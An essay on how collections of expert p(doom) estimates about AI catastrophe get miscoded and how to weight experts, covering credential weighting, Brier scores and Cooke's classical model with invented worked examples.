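Dates can also be wrong. Wikipedia's table lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, with a p(doom) of 5–50% dated May 2025. The source is a written interview from 2011, and May 2025 is when a Wikipedia editor looked it up. The table also omits that Legg was answering a question about "badly done AI" and was talking about the first year after human-level AI arrives.

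The largest differences between recorded beliefs come from which proposition each source records. In April 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI arriving, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same period. Wikipedia rounds the second figure to 50% and uses it as his p(doom). AI Opinions uses a podcast from the same month, in which Christiano gave 10–20% for an AI takeover that leaves many or most people dead, and codes this as "little chance". A reader could easily conclude that he had changed his mind. *quick polls on agi doom*, a forum post that asked people what they count as doom, notes that many longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) would call permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe even if human welfare rose rapidly. PauseAI, which campaigns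 for a halt to AI development, warns that the figures in its *List of p(doom) values* are hard to compare, but still ranks everyone in one list.

Shortening the period a forecast covers can turn a correct figure into a much stronger claim. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger posted a figure of over 10% for "the next decade", which runs to 2036. Shendruk quotes the post correctly but then restates it as a chance of destruction "by 2030". The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) uses "this decade", although the article itself has the right wording. If the risk were spread evenly over the ten years, 10% by September 2036 would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030. Jacob Coxon had spoken of "the end of the decade" when he resigned, so his statement may have been confused with Hubinger's.

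A summary can just as easily drop the conditions attached to an estimate. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a p(doom) of 50%, but only if someone creates superintelligence. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, gives 40% and explains that the other 60% consists largely of "we can pause". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, object to single p(doom) figures because a high number may mean that the world can't prevent a catastrophe, or that it could but won't. A record should therefore state what the person assumed about governments and companies.

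Editors also turn ranges into single values. The alignment researcher Jan Leike agreed with an interviewer's range of 10% to 90%, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom said "bigger than 5% and lower than 95%". AI Opinions codes both as "about even", although neither singled out 50%. Wikipedia lists Holden Karnofsky at 10–90%, but he wasn't giving an estimate. He said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover, if transformative AI arrives soon, under 10% or over 90%.

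Suppose that G, in the eight-person panel, said only "10% to 90%" and an editor recorded the midpoint, 50%. The panel's equal-weight mean of 22.9% could then be anything from 17.9% to 27.9%, depending on where in the range G's real belief lies. It is better to keep the range and publish both the lowest and highest means. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* draws ranges as ranges and marks people who build or fund the systems in question. It also groups people by their reasoning about whether outside controls can work, but that grouping is an editorial judgement and needs its own supporting quotations.

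### Inferring an answer

FindingConsensus.AI relied on inference from the start. In 2024 its team estimated how public figures and organisations would answer questions about SB 1047, a California bill to regulate developers of the largest AI models. The author justified this by saying that people often make a view clear without answering the exact question. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, for example, had made clear that it thought the bill would damage the industry and perhaps drive companies out of San Francisco. He considered it fair to show the firm as believing that the bill would "almost certainly" hamstring the AI industry, although the editors had added that degree of certainty themselves.

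He decided not to go further and guess the views of organisations that had said nothing, because readers don't expect wholly invented positions and the site depended on their seeing it as legitimate. He had been tempted to, partly because vagueness currently protects these organisations from criticism. He also worried about misrepresenting people, so he labelled the answers as estimates and offered a way to correct them. If a journalist repeated an estimate without the label, he considered that the journalist's error. The site would also bear some responsibility, because a screenshot of a chart can easily leave out the explanation around it.

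People he spoke to were wary of one team making so many editorial decisions, and he found no method that everyone thought fair. He mildly supported the bill and said so. Most of the money came from an organisation he didn't have permission to name. His support for the bill and the unnamed funder matter more for imputed positions than for quotations, because readers can check a quotation but have to trust an editor's guess. The best result may have been that several people happily posted statements for the site to use, so it no longer had to guess their positions.

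AI Opinions labels each entry as "clearly stated", a "related statement" or an "editors estimate". Of its 22 answers on extinction, 4 are clearly stated, 4 are related statements and 14 are editors' estimates. The labels are honest, but many of the estimates don't follow from the quotations:

- Sam Altman is "very unlikely" because he signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
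- Mark Zuckerberg is "very unlikely" because he dismissed existential risks from work "in the next year".
- The forecasting site Metaculus is "probably not" because its median forecaster gave a 47% chance of a "positive transition" to a world with superhuman AI. The other 53% includes many bad outcomes short of extinction.

Altman's entry is the most instructive, because *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* cites signatures on the same statement as evidence of serious concern. The statement contains no probability, so someone who puts extinction at 1% could sign it, as could someone who puts it at 50%. Not signing is also hard to interpret. The mathematician Timothy Gowers declined to sign a letter by Fields medallists in September 2026, and then joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute. Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that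 he joined because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. An editor who knew only about the two decisions could wrongly infer indifference from the first and alarm from the second.

Mapping AI, a database of people in American AI policy, scores each person's beliefs using a weighted average in which their own submission counts for more than outsiders' observations. Suppose that D on the eight-person panel submits 5%, two observers guess 20%, and D's submission counts double. The record would show 12.5%, a figure that none of the three gave. Once someone has answered for themselves, outside guesses should no longer affect their recorded position, though a large gap between the answer and the guesses is a good reason to ask a follow-up question.

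### People who disappear from the record

Readers complained that the podcast compilation, whose estimates ranged from 10% to 99%, left out everyone with a low estimate. Guests on AI safety podcasts tend to take the risk seriously, and sceptics such as Yann LeCun seldom appear on them. The compiler accepted the criticism and asked for episodes with people whose estimates were under 5%. On the eight-person panel, leaving out the three members with estimates below 5% raises the mean from 22.9% to 36%.

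People who reject the question, as Narayanan and Kapoor do in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, are harder to include. A table of percentages has no place for their view, and entering it as 0% turns an argument about evidence into a confident forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor do not reject forecasting in general, since Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. A collection needs separate entries for "rejects the question", "declined to answer" and "no statement found", and should show the number of people in each group next to the average.

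### Language models as coders

A reader of the FindingConsensus.AI announcement suggested that a language model could sort public figures' statements, with a human approving each result. Recent tests support this when the model is given the text. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), 13 models and three doctoral students classified texts from 14 political science studies. Agreement was scored on a scale where 1 means coders always agree and 0 means they agree no more than by chance. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, they scored 0.61 with one another, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the students scored only 0.28 with one another, and those same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. The students, who also wrote the paper, had no joint training, so a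 well-prepared team would probably set a higher standard for the models.

Tests of stance detection have found similar results. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students all agreed with one another on only 15 of 40 statements, and the model was at least as close to the consensus as an individual student in 94% of comparisons. In *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), two people agreed with each other more than the model agreed with either of them, with an agreement score of 0.77 against 0.62 and 0.58. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) reports 87% accuracy on Reddit comments about the war in Gaza with a carefully written prompt, and 84% with a plain one.

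High average accuracy is less reassuring if the errors are all in the same direction. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), 67.5% of a set of tweets opposed abortion, but one model labelled only 27.9% as opposed and two others 43.9%, because all three labelled many of the opposing tweets neutral. The same error in a collection on AI risk would make experts look more moderate and closer to agreement than they are.

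Asking a model what someone believes, without giving it a source, is much riskier. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, asked seven models how strongly Japanese and South Korean parties emphasised various issues in their manifestos. The models named the party with the strongest emphasis 58% of the time, compared with 22% for the best fixed guess. When they had to place a single party on a four-level scale, they were right 22% of the time, while always choosing the lowest level would have scored 38%. With the correct levels in the prompt, they scored 96%. If AI risk works the same way, a model may correctly rank Eliezer Yudkowsky as more worried than LeCun and still make up a percentage for each.

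Instructions can make the problem worse. The prompt in *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) instructs the model to give a best estimate even for unfamiliar political actors, and to mark those estimates as low-confidence. This works if the confidence score is kept with the answer. For a collection of named people, it is safer to instruct the model to answer "unknown", though models differ in how often they give that answer. In a test by Attia and Chudziak that invited models to report a lack of knowledge, Claude Sonnet did so for 54% of placements and Gemini Flash for none.

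None of these tests involved estimates of the probability of extinction. Recording one means extracting a number, a time horizon and any conditions, as well as the person's position. Editors should compare a model's coding with human coding on a sample of real quotations about AI risk before trusting it with this task.

### Public statements and private beliefs

Even a correctly coded quotation shows only what someone said, which may differ from what they believe. Shendruk suspects that AI insiders benefit from talk of extinction because it draws attention away from the harm AI does today and from those who profit from it. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of the opposite, playing down the power of what they are building. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* reports that another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, said people closest to the technology tend to grow more concerned as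 they become more senior.

Neither Coxon's nor Marks's testimony is enough to change any named person's record. An executive may overstate their worry to seem responsible, or understate it to keep customers. Anonymous surveys can partly check for this. If staff at a company gave much higher risk estimates anonymously than their colleagues do in public, that would suggest public understatement, provided that both groups answered the same question and had similar jobs. Until such a comparison exists, editors should label a quoted figure "public statement" and not adjust it for suspected motives.

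### A sample record and a procedure

**How Hubinger's statement could be recorded**

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person and role | Evan Hubinger, leads alignment research at Anthropic |
| Source and date | His own post on X, 8 September 2026 |
| Exact words | "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" |
| Proposition | AI kills all humans |
| Time horizon | September 2036 |
| Conditions | None stated |
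| Recorded answer | More than 10%, with no upper limit given |
| How obtained | Quotation |
| Coders' confidence | High for the figure, slightly lower for the exact end date |
| Coded by | Names of both coders, with both versions if they differed |
| Person's reply | Blank until he confirms or corrects the record |
| Review by | September 2027, or when he gives a new figure |

The following procedure would prevent most of the errors described above.

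1. Write the coding rules before collecting quotations, including what to do with ranges, jokes and a guest who merely agrees with the interviewer. In one task that Nakamura and colleagues tested, clearer rules raised agreement between human coders from 0.27 to 0.64.
2. Have two people code every quotation separately, if possible without the speaker's name. Someone who knows that LeCun is a sceptic may read scepticism into a neutral sentence. Publish how often the two agreed.
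3. Run several language models on the same passages and send those on which they disagree for closer review. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed about three times as much on texts that also divided people.
4. Let a third person settle plain mistakes. If two readings are both defensible, keep both and calculate the summary each way.
5. Send the record to the person before publication, and don't treat silence as approval. Corrections can catch errors that coders would miss: Hinton once put Yudkowsky's confidence in disaster at "99.999" per cent, and the companion page to Yudkowsky's own book rejects that figure as "an insane degree of confidence". If someone asks to leave the collection, delete any imputed position but keep accurate quotations, or people with embarrassing records could remove themselves from the average.
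6. Give every position an expiry date. A year is a reasonable default, since Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, went from about 20% to over 80% in two years. Some positions expire sooner: forecasts of what SB 1047 would do lost their purpose when California's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. Expired positions can stay on the site with their dates, but they should no longer count towards a current average.

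## Weighting by credentials

A credential weight gives people with higher standing in their field a larger share of the summary. The usual measures count citations, the references that other papers make to a researcher's work. A researcher whose six papers have 50, 18, 7, 4, 3 and 0 citations has a total of 82 and an h-index of 4, because four of the papers have at least 4 citations each but there aren't five with at least 5. Another researcher, whose three papers have 5,000, 3 and 1 citations, has a total of 5,004 but an h-index of only 2. One famous paper can produce a high citation count, but a high h-index requires many well-cited papers.

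Other credentials are harder to turn into weights. Seniority is easy to count in years, but an editor who weights people by post has to decide how much more weight to give a professor than a lecturer. With peer nomination, the organisers ask people in a field to name those whose judgement they trust, then weight each person by the number of nominations, so the weights depend on whom the organisers ask.

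The case for credentials is that anyone can look them up, they are hard to fake, and people who know the subject award them. An h-index of 60, for example, requires at least 60 papers and 3,600 citations. An editor who relies on such figures is harder to accuse of favouritism, although the editor still chooses which credential to use.

### What credentials tell a layperson

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson who can't judge a subject directly can still choose sensibly between two experts who disagree about it. He lists five sources of evidence:

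- the arguments that each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- other experts' appraisals of the two, including formal credentials
- signs of interests or biases
- their track records

Credentials reflect how other experts have appraised someone. They don't show whether that person has a reason to distort the truth, which can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Credentials also don't show how often someone has been right, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence a layperson can get.

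Credentials also partly measure agreement with the field. Goldman points out that established experts certify newcomers who have mastered the field's methods and accept what it regards as its basic facts. So if most of the field's members share a mistake, the people with the best credentials will probably share it too.

Goldman uses probability theory to show when another expert's agreement adds no evidence. Suppose expert X would accept a claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. Someone who starts at 50% and learns that X accepts the claim should move to 67%. If a second expert, Y, is equally reliable and judges independently, Y's agreement should raise the figure to 80%. But if Y follows X four times out of five, whether X is right or wrong, the figure should stay at 67%.

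The same reasoning applies to citations. A hundred citations are good evidence that a researcher's work is sound if they come from critical readers, but not if they come from followers who would have cited it anyway. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle doesn't hold in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower who chose a leader carefully does add some evidence, but a citation count doesn't show how carefully anyone chose.

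### The climate precedent

The best-known comparison of two sides' credentials is *Expert credibility in climate change* (Anderegg, Prall and colleagues, 2010). It sorted 1,372 climate researchers by whether they accepted that human emissions had caused most of the warming of the past half-century, then compared the two groups' publications and citations. It counted researchers as "convinced" if they had contributed to the scientific part of a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) or signed statements supporting its conclusions, and as "unconvinced" if they had signed sceptical statements.

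A researcher needed at least 20 climate papers to count as a climate expert. About 80% of the unconvinced had fewer, compared with under 10% of the convinced. Among those who qualified, the convinced had written a mean of 119 climate papers and the unconvinced 60. Scientific American reported that 93 unconvinced researchers qualified, which implies that the full list included about 465. The unconvinced therefore made up about a third of the full list, 10% of the 908 people who qualified, and 2.5% of the 200 most prolific. The share on the full list is weak evidence about scientists in general, because the names came from petitions and a list of IPCC authors.

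Critics objected that journals may turn away sceptical papers, which would leave sceptics with short publication lists however good they are. Anderegg and colleagues replied that this was an unsupported assertion, and that their data came from Google Scholar, which also indexes journals open to sceptical work. They also cited data on doctorates, which don't depend on journals. In a sample of the unconvinced, 30% had no documented doctorate in a natural science, compared with an estimated 5% of publishing climate scientists. Among the unconvinced who did have one, nearly half specialised in geology.

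That is a good answer for publications, since differences in training arise before any journal can reject a paper. It is weaker for citations, because a researcher on the majority side has more colleagues working on similar questions and will collect more citations than an equally able dissenter. The conclusion is more secure because a separate survey, which asked earth scientists directly, also found that 97% of active climate researchers agreed that human activity was a significant factor.

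Credentials were informative in the climate case for several reasons that don't apply to AI risk. The question was about warming that had already happened, so people who published on it had to deal with measurements. The two positions were also easy to tell apart. Only three of the 1,372 researchers appeared on both sides, two of them by mistake. Opinions on AI risk don't divide so neatly, and readers can infer little about someone's estimate of the risk from their signature on a public statement.

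Climate change and AI risk differ most when the definition of an expert is narrowed. Some critics wanted Anderegg and colleagues to count only researchers who study whether humans are causing the warming. The team replied that this would leave virtually nobody on the unconvinced side, so it would have strengthened their result. For AI risk, a narrower definition can reverse the result, as the eight-person panel below shows.

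Citations in machine learning identify people who understand how AI systems work, just as citations in climate science identify people who understand the climate, so one condition for weighting by credentials carries over. It is unclear how much understanding AI systems helps anyone predict a catastrophe.

### Does standing predict accuracy?

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether highly regarded experts give better answers. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health. After briefly describing their careers, the participants privately rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well they would do. They then answered five to ten factual questions from their own field, discussed the answers, and answered again.

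People agreed closely about who the experts were. Their ratings of themselves had a correlation of 0.85 with the ratings others gave them, where 1 would be a perfect match. This held even in workshops where most participants were strangers and had only heard each other speak for about a minute. People with more years of experience also received higher ratings.

The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Burgman and colleagues calculated 12 correlations between rating and accuracy, one before and one after discussion in each workshop, and none was statistically significant. These results don't rule out a weak relationship, because groups of 13 to 25 people are too small to detect one reliably. Higher-rated people did somewhat better in nine of the 12 cases, and the average correlation was about 0.2 in their favour. If that is right, status accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy,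 which is weak grounds for giving one person ten times another's weight.

The group's average answer did about as well as the answer of its most highly rated member, or better. Part of the group's advantage came from discussion, because the comparison used the group's answers from after the discussion and the individual's answers from before it.

Later studies had similar results. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes an experiment in which people predicted whether published research findings would hold up when repeated. It found no link between participants' accuracy and their education, publications, training or experience. The participants in all these studies already had some relevant background, so the results show only that credentials are a poor way to rank qualified people. A qualified person may still be more accurate than a random member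 of the public.

Credentials are probably an even weaker guide to accuracy on questions about extinction. Burgman and colleagues note that experience improves judgement where feedback is quick and clear, as in weather forecasting; AI researchers have had no such feedback on forecasts of human extinction.

### Citations and views on AI risk

In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues grouped respondents by citations and experience, and reported what share of each group gave extremely bad long-run outcomes at least a 5% chance.

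**Standing and concern in the AI Impacts survey**

| Group | Gave at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 5 or more years in their field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in their field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in their field | 48.0% |

The groups overlap, since everyone with 10,000 citations also has 1,000. Citations make little difference, as the most cited researchers are within two points of the whole sample. Time in the field matters more, and weighting by seniority would somewhat reduce the level of concern in the survey's result. Long experience may have taught senior researchers to distrust grand predictions or left them attached to older ideas about what AI can do, but the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

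The same appendix compares respondents by how much they had thought about the subject, but one table is hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. It reports that 71% of those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought about them little. Another table gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, and a group's median can't be 5% if 71% of its members answered above 10%. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the 71% is best left out of any argument about expertise.

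A much smaller comparison shows how easily a few experts can produce a pattern. In *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, Macdonald looked up the h-indexes of ten AI experts who had answered that question on the website Metafact. Eight considered such a threat unlikely and two considered it likely or nearly certain. Macdonald then added Yann LeCun to the sceptics and Eliezer Yudkowsky to the worried, although neither had answered the question.

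**Mean h-index in Macdonald's comparison**

| | Sceptical | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| The ten who answered | 28.3 (8 people) | 30.5 (2 people) |
| With LeCun and Yudkowsky added | 40.7 (9 people) | 24.7 (3 people) |

Among the people who answered, those who were worried had a slightly higher mean h-index. The two additions reversed the order, mainly because LeCun's h-index is 140. Weighting by citations would give LeCun 84% of the total weight. When Macdonald shared the post on the forum SneerClub, the summary there was that concern falls as citations rise, "with the exception of R. Yampolskiy". But Yampolskiy was one of only two worried people who had answered, so treating him as an exception removes half of the evidence on that side.

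The answers also show that a distinguished record in AI doesn't guarantee a reliable forecast about it. Alan Bundy, who has an h-index of 45, expected that each AI system would automate only a narrowly defined task for the foreseeable future. That prediction no longer holds, because general-purpose models now write software, translate and prove theorems. Bundy may still be right that AI won't threaten humanity.

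### Broad and narrow expertise

On the eight-person panel, two reasonable credentials give very different answers.

**Credential weights on the eight-person panel (all figures invented)**

| Person | Probability (%) | Weight by h-index | Weight by AI safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 30.0% | 0% |
| B | 1 | 12.0% | 0% |
| C | 2 | 8.0% | 2% |
| D | 5 | 6.0% | 4% |
| E | 10 | 4.0% | 20% |
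| F | 20 | 36.0% | 24% |
| G | 50 | 2.4% | 30% |
| H | 95 | 1.6% | 20% |
| **Weighted average** | | **10.9%** | **41.0%** |
| Effective number of voices | | 4.1 | 4.4 |

The h-index counts work on any subject. A has 30% of the weight despite having written no papers on AI safety, and A's h-index may come entirely from work on image compression. F has even more influence, contributing 7.2 of the weighted average's 10.9 percentage points. Without F, the average would be 5.8%.

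Counting AI safety papers is a narrow measure that favours people who know the arguments about catastrophe, but many of them chose the field because they were already worried. G and H together contribute 34 of the 41 points. Goldman distinguishes people who know a field's evidence and opinions from experts in the stronger sense, who are also largely right about its main questions. A long list of safety papers is good evidence of the first kind of expertise, but nobody yet knows who has the second.

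Climate science mostly avoids this dilemma because people can study the climate whatever they believe about the cause of warming, whereas few people make a career of preventing an AI catastrophe they consider absurd. Field found that familiarity with safety concepts goes with concern, but not which came first. It would help to know what safety researchers believed before they started safety work, because if their estimates of the risk were already high, their agreement today is weaker evidence than it seems.

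Combining the two measures doesn't solve the problem. Averaging the two sets of weights gives 26.0%, but the equal split is arbitrary. Multiplying each person's h-index by their number of safety papers gives 22.9%, the same as the panel's plain average. This match is a coincidence, because F has 79% of the weight and the result is mostly F's estimate of 20%, with small contributions from five other people.

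It is better to publish both results and explain the difference. The panel's answer is 10.9% when weighted by general standing and 41.0% when weighted by safety publications. Readers who see both figures can tell that the answer depends mostly on the choice of expertise, which a single figure of 26.0% would hide.

### Distortions and how to detect them

Researchers in large, fast-moving fields have more colleagues who can cite them. A safety researcher may therefore have a lower h-index than an equally respected specialist in computer vision. One reader of Macdonald's forum post complained that it judged AI researchers by h-index guidelines meant for medicine. If people from one large field take nearly all the top places in a ranking, that is a sign of this distortion. Dividing each person's score by the typical score in their specialty shows how much of the ranking depends on field size.

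The choice of database can matter as much as the field. Another reader reported that the same person had an h-index of 8 on Semantic Scholar and 20 on Google Scholar. If switching databases raised H's score on the panel from 8 to 20, the weighted average would rise from 10.9% to 12.9%.

Age inflates the h-index because papers go on collecting citations and the score never falls. Jorge Hirsch, the physicist who devised the index, suggested dividing it by the length of a career. By his standard, about 1 point per year marks a successful scientist and about 2 an outstanding one. If B has worked for 30 years and G for six, and both have gained 2 points a year, B has five times G's weight. An editor can check for this effect by calculating the average with and without Hirsch's correction. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* warns that conventional criteria for choosing experts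 tend to favour older people, and often men.

Unpublished laboratory work causes the opposite error. A researcher who joins an AI company and stops publishing may know more each year about the most advanced systems while their credentials barely change. Signs of this distortion include publication records that stop when researchers join a company, or company staff who make up a third of a panel but have a tenth of the weight. *Attribution of Illnesses Transmitted by Food and Water to Comprehensive Transmission Pathways* describes an American study whose organisers looked at experts' work history and experience instead of requiring a publication record, which could have excluded qualified experts who seldom publish.

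Allies can raise their scores by citing each other. Some of this is innocent, since people in a small field have few others to cite. Readers of Macdonald's post wondered how far Yudkowsky's h-index would fall without citations from his own institute and similar organisations. Anyone can test this by removing citations from co-authors and close colleagues and recalculating the weights. The test should apply to every panel member, because mainstream researchers have allies too, and usually more of them.

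### A threshold instead of a weight

Credentials are better at separating qualified people from unqualified ones than at ranking the qualified, so they usually work better as an entry requirement than as a weight. Everyone who meets the requirement can then have equal weight, or a weight based on something else. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* offers some direct support. Among its 76 participants, most of whom had previously given expert advice on the Great Barrier Reef, accuracy didn't clearly differ by title, age or employer. Participants whom others had recommended did no better, which is a reason for caution about peer nomination. But people with at least one technical report or reviewed paper were somewhat better at judging how confident to be than people with none.

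It makes sense to use a credential as a threshold when it shows that someone can understand the question but having more of it doesn't indicate better judgement. One serious paper on AI may show that a person knows how the systems work, but a hundredth is little further evidence that they can judge the risk of extinction. Opinions should be weighted by a credential only if people with more of it have answered similar questions more accurately. A summary meant only to report what high-standing researchers believe can be weighted by citations without that evidence, as long as it is labelled that way.

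Thresholds stop one famous person from dominating, but they still require a choice between broad and narrow expertise. If an expert needs an h-index of at least 30 or at least ten safety papers, all eight panel members qualify and the mean is 22.9%. If an expert needs an h-index of at least 30 and at least one safety paper, only C, D and F qualify and the mean is 9%.

The exact cut-off can matter too. Requiring an h-index of 10 excludes only H, but lowers the mean from 22.9% to 12.6%. Organisers should therefore set the threshold before they see anyone's position, allow more than one way to meet it so that company researchers aren't shut out, and publish the result for a slightly higher and a slightly lower cut-off.

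## Weighting by tested accuracy

Performance weights are based on people's answers to test questions, which are a more direct sign of good judgement than credentials. A newcomer with no publications can therefore earn a larger weight than a famous professor.

The selection of superforecasters is a simple version of this idea. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, held a five-year forecasting tournament, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock's team picked a small group of top performers from more than 3,000 volunteers. Colson and Cooke (2017) point out in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that this amounts to giving 98% of the participants a weight of zero.

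Weighting experts by tested accuracy assumes that those who do better on the test questions will also do better on the question that matters. There is good evidence for this in some technical fields, but very little for forecasts of human extinction from AI.

### The Brier score

The usual way to mark a probability forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that doesn't:

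((0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²) ÷ 2 = (0.04 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.065

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters can also expect their best score when they report what they believe. A person who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%.

The Brier score is not much use for comparing small probabilities. On the eight-person panel, A gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance and D gives it 5%. If no catastrophe happens, A scores 0.000001 and D scores 0.0025. One mediocre forecast on another question would far outweigh that difference. Telling A's and D's accuracy apart would take dozens of similar events. Even if D's 5% were right, there would be about a 5% chance that none of 60 independent events of this kind happened.

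Roger Cooke, a mathematician who has worked on expert judgement since the 1980s, has a different objection, which is that the Brier score can favour a forecaster whose percentages can't be taken literally. In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke imagines two people who forecast rain for 1,000 days. It rains on 5% of the days when the first says 5%, on 15% of the days when the first says 15%, and so on. The second uses each percentage as often as the first does, but it never rains on the days below 50% and always rains on the days above. The second still gets the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17 (lower is better).

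Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would also prefer the second forecaster. But readers of a summary of AI risk take "5%" at face value, so it matters a great deal to them whether events a forecaster calls 5% likely happen about 5% of the time. This property is called calibration, and it is the first priority in Cooke's own method.

### The classical model

Cooke named the method the classical model because it resembles classical hypothesis testing. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment*, sets out the procedure:

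1. **Test questions.** The organisers write questions from the experts' own field that have numerical answers. The experts don't know the answers, but the organisers do or soon will. Ten questions is a common number.
2. **Percentiles.** For each quantity, every expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. An expert who gives 20, 50 and 90 thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below 20, an even chance that it is below 50, and a 95% chance that it is below 90. The three numbers create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.
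3. **Calibration.** The organisers count how many true values fell into each interval and measure how far the result is from those percentages. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.
4. **Information.** This score is higher for experts who give narrow ranges. It compares each expert's answers with an even spread over a range that covers the whole panel's answers.
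5. **Cut-off.** The raw weight is calibration multiplied by information, but experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get zero. The organisers choose the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the test questions.
6. **Normalised weights.** Dividing each raw weight by the total gives the final weights.

The distance in step 3 comes from a formula in which N is the number of questions, s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true values in the four intervals, and "ln" is the natural logarithm:

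distance = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

A standard statistical table (chi-square with three degrees of freedom) converts the distance into the calibration score. As an example, three invented specialists, J, K and L, each answer ten questions. For J, one true value falls in the lowest interval, four in each of the middle two and one in the highest, so the distance is 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.1 ln 2), or about 0.89.

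**Three specialists and ten test questions (all figures invented)**

| Specialist | True values in the four intervals | Distance | Calibration | Information | Raw weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 43% |
| K | 4, 2, 1, 3 | 21.1 | 0.0001 | 2.0 | 0 (below cut-off) | 0% |
| L | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 57% |

K was supposed to be 90% sure of each range, but seven of the ten true values fell outside. K's ranges were by far the narrowest. That would have doubled or quadrupled a well-calibrated expert's weight, but it can't make up for a calibration score thousands of times lower than the others'. Even without a cut-off, K would get only 0.02% of the weight. L's ranges contained every true value and were narrower than J's, so L gets the most weight despite a lower calibration score.

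Experts like K are common in practice. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) analysed 49 studies on subjects such as volcanoes, melting ice sheets and airport safety. Only 133 of the 516 experts had a calibration score above 0.05. The best and worst scores in a study generally differed by a factor of at least 10,000.

Such large differences can leave very few people with any influence. In 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the most widely used version of the method gave the same result as using the best expert's answers alone. The weights rest on about ten questions, few enough for luck to put the wrong expert first. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, compares a perfectly calibrated expert with one whose 90% ranges catch only 60% of true values. The overconfident expert gets the higher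 calibration score 14% of the time with ten questions and 24% of the time with five.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

A method that uses test questions to set the weights will naturally do well on those questions. In most studies, the answers to the target questions aren't known in time to check the method against them, so researchers use cross-validation. They set the weights with some of the test questions and check the result on the rest.

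Colson and Cooke did this with 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, using 80% of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to hold back two, and they averaged the results over all 45. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. By 2019, Cooke and colleagues had extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights won in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of so many wins would be less than one in a million.

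These comparisons measured success as calibration multiplied by information. On calibration alone, equal weights did better on the held-back questions, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights. Performance weights won overall because they produced much narrower ranges. Narrower ranges help an engineer decide how high to build a flood wall, but p(doom) is a single probability, so it has no range to narrow. The evidence on single best guesses is mixed. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis of 75 million test predictions in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth 74% of the time, while Cooke mentions an earlier experiment that showed no significant difference.

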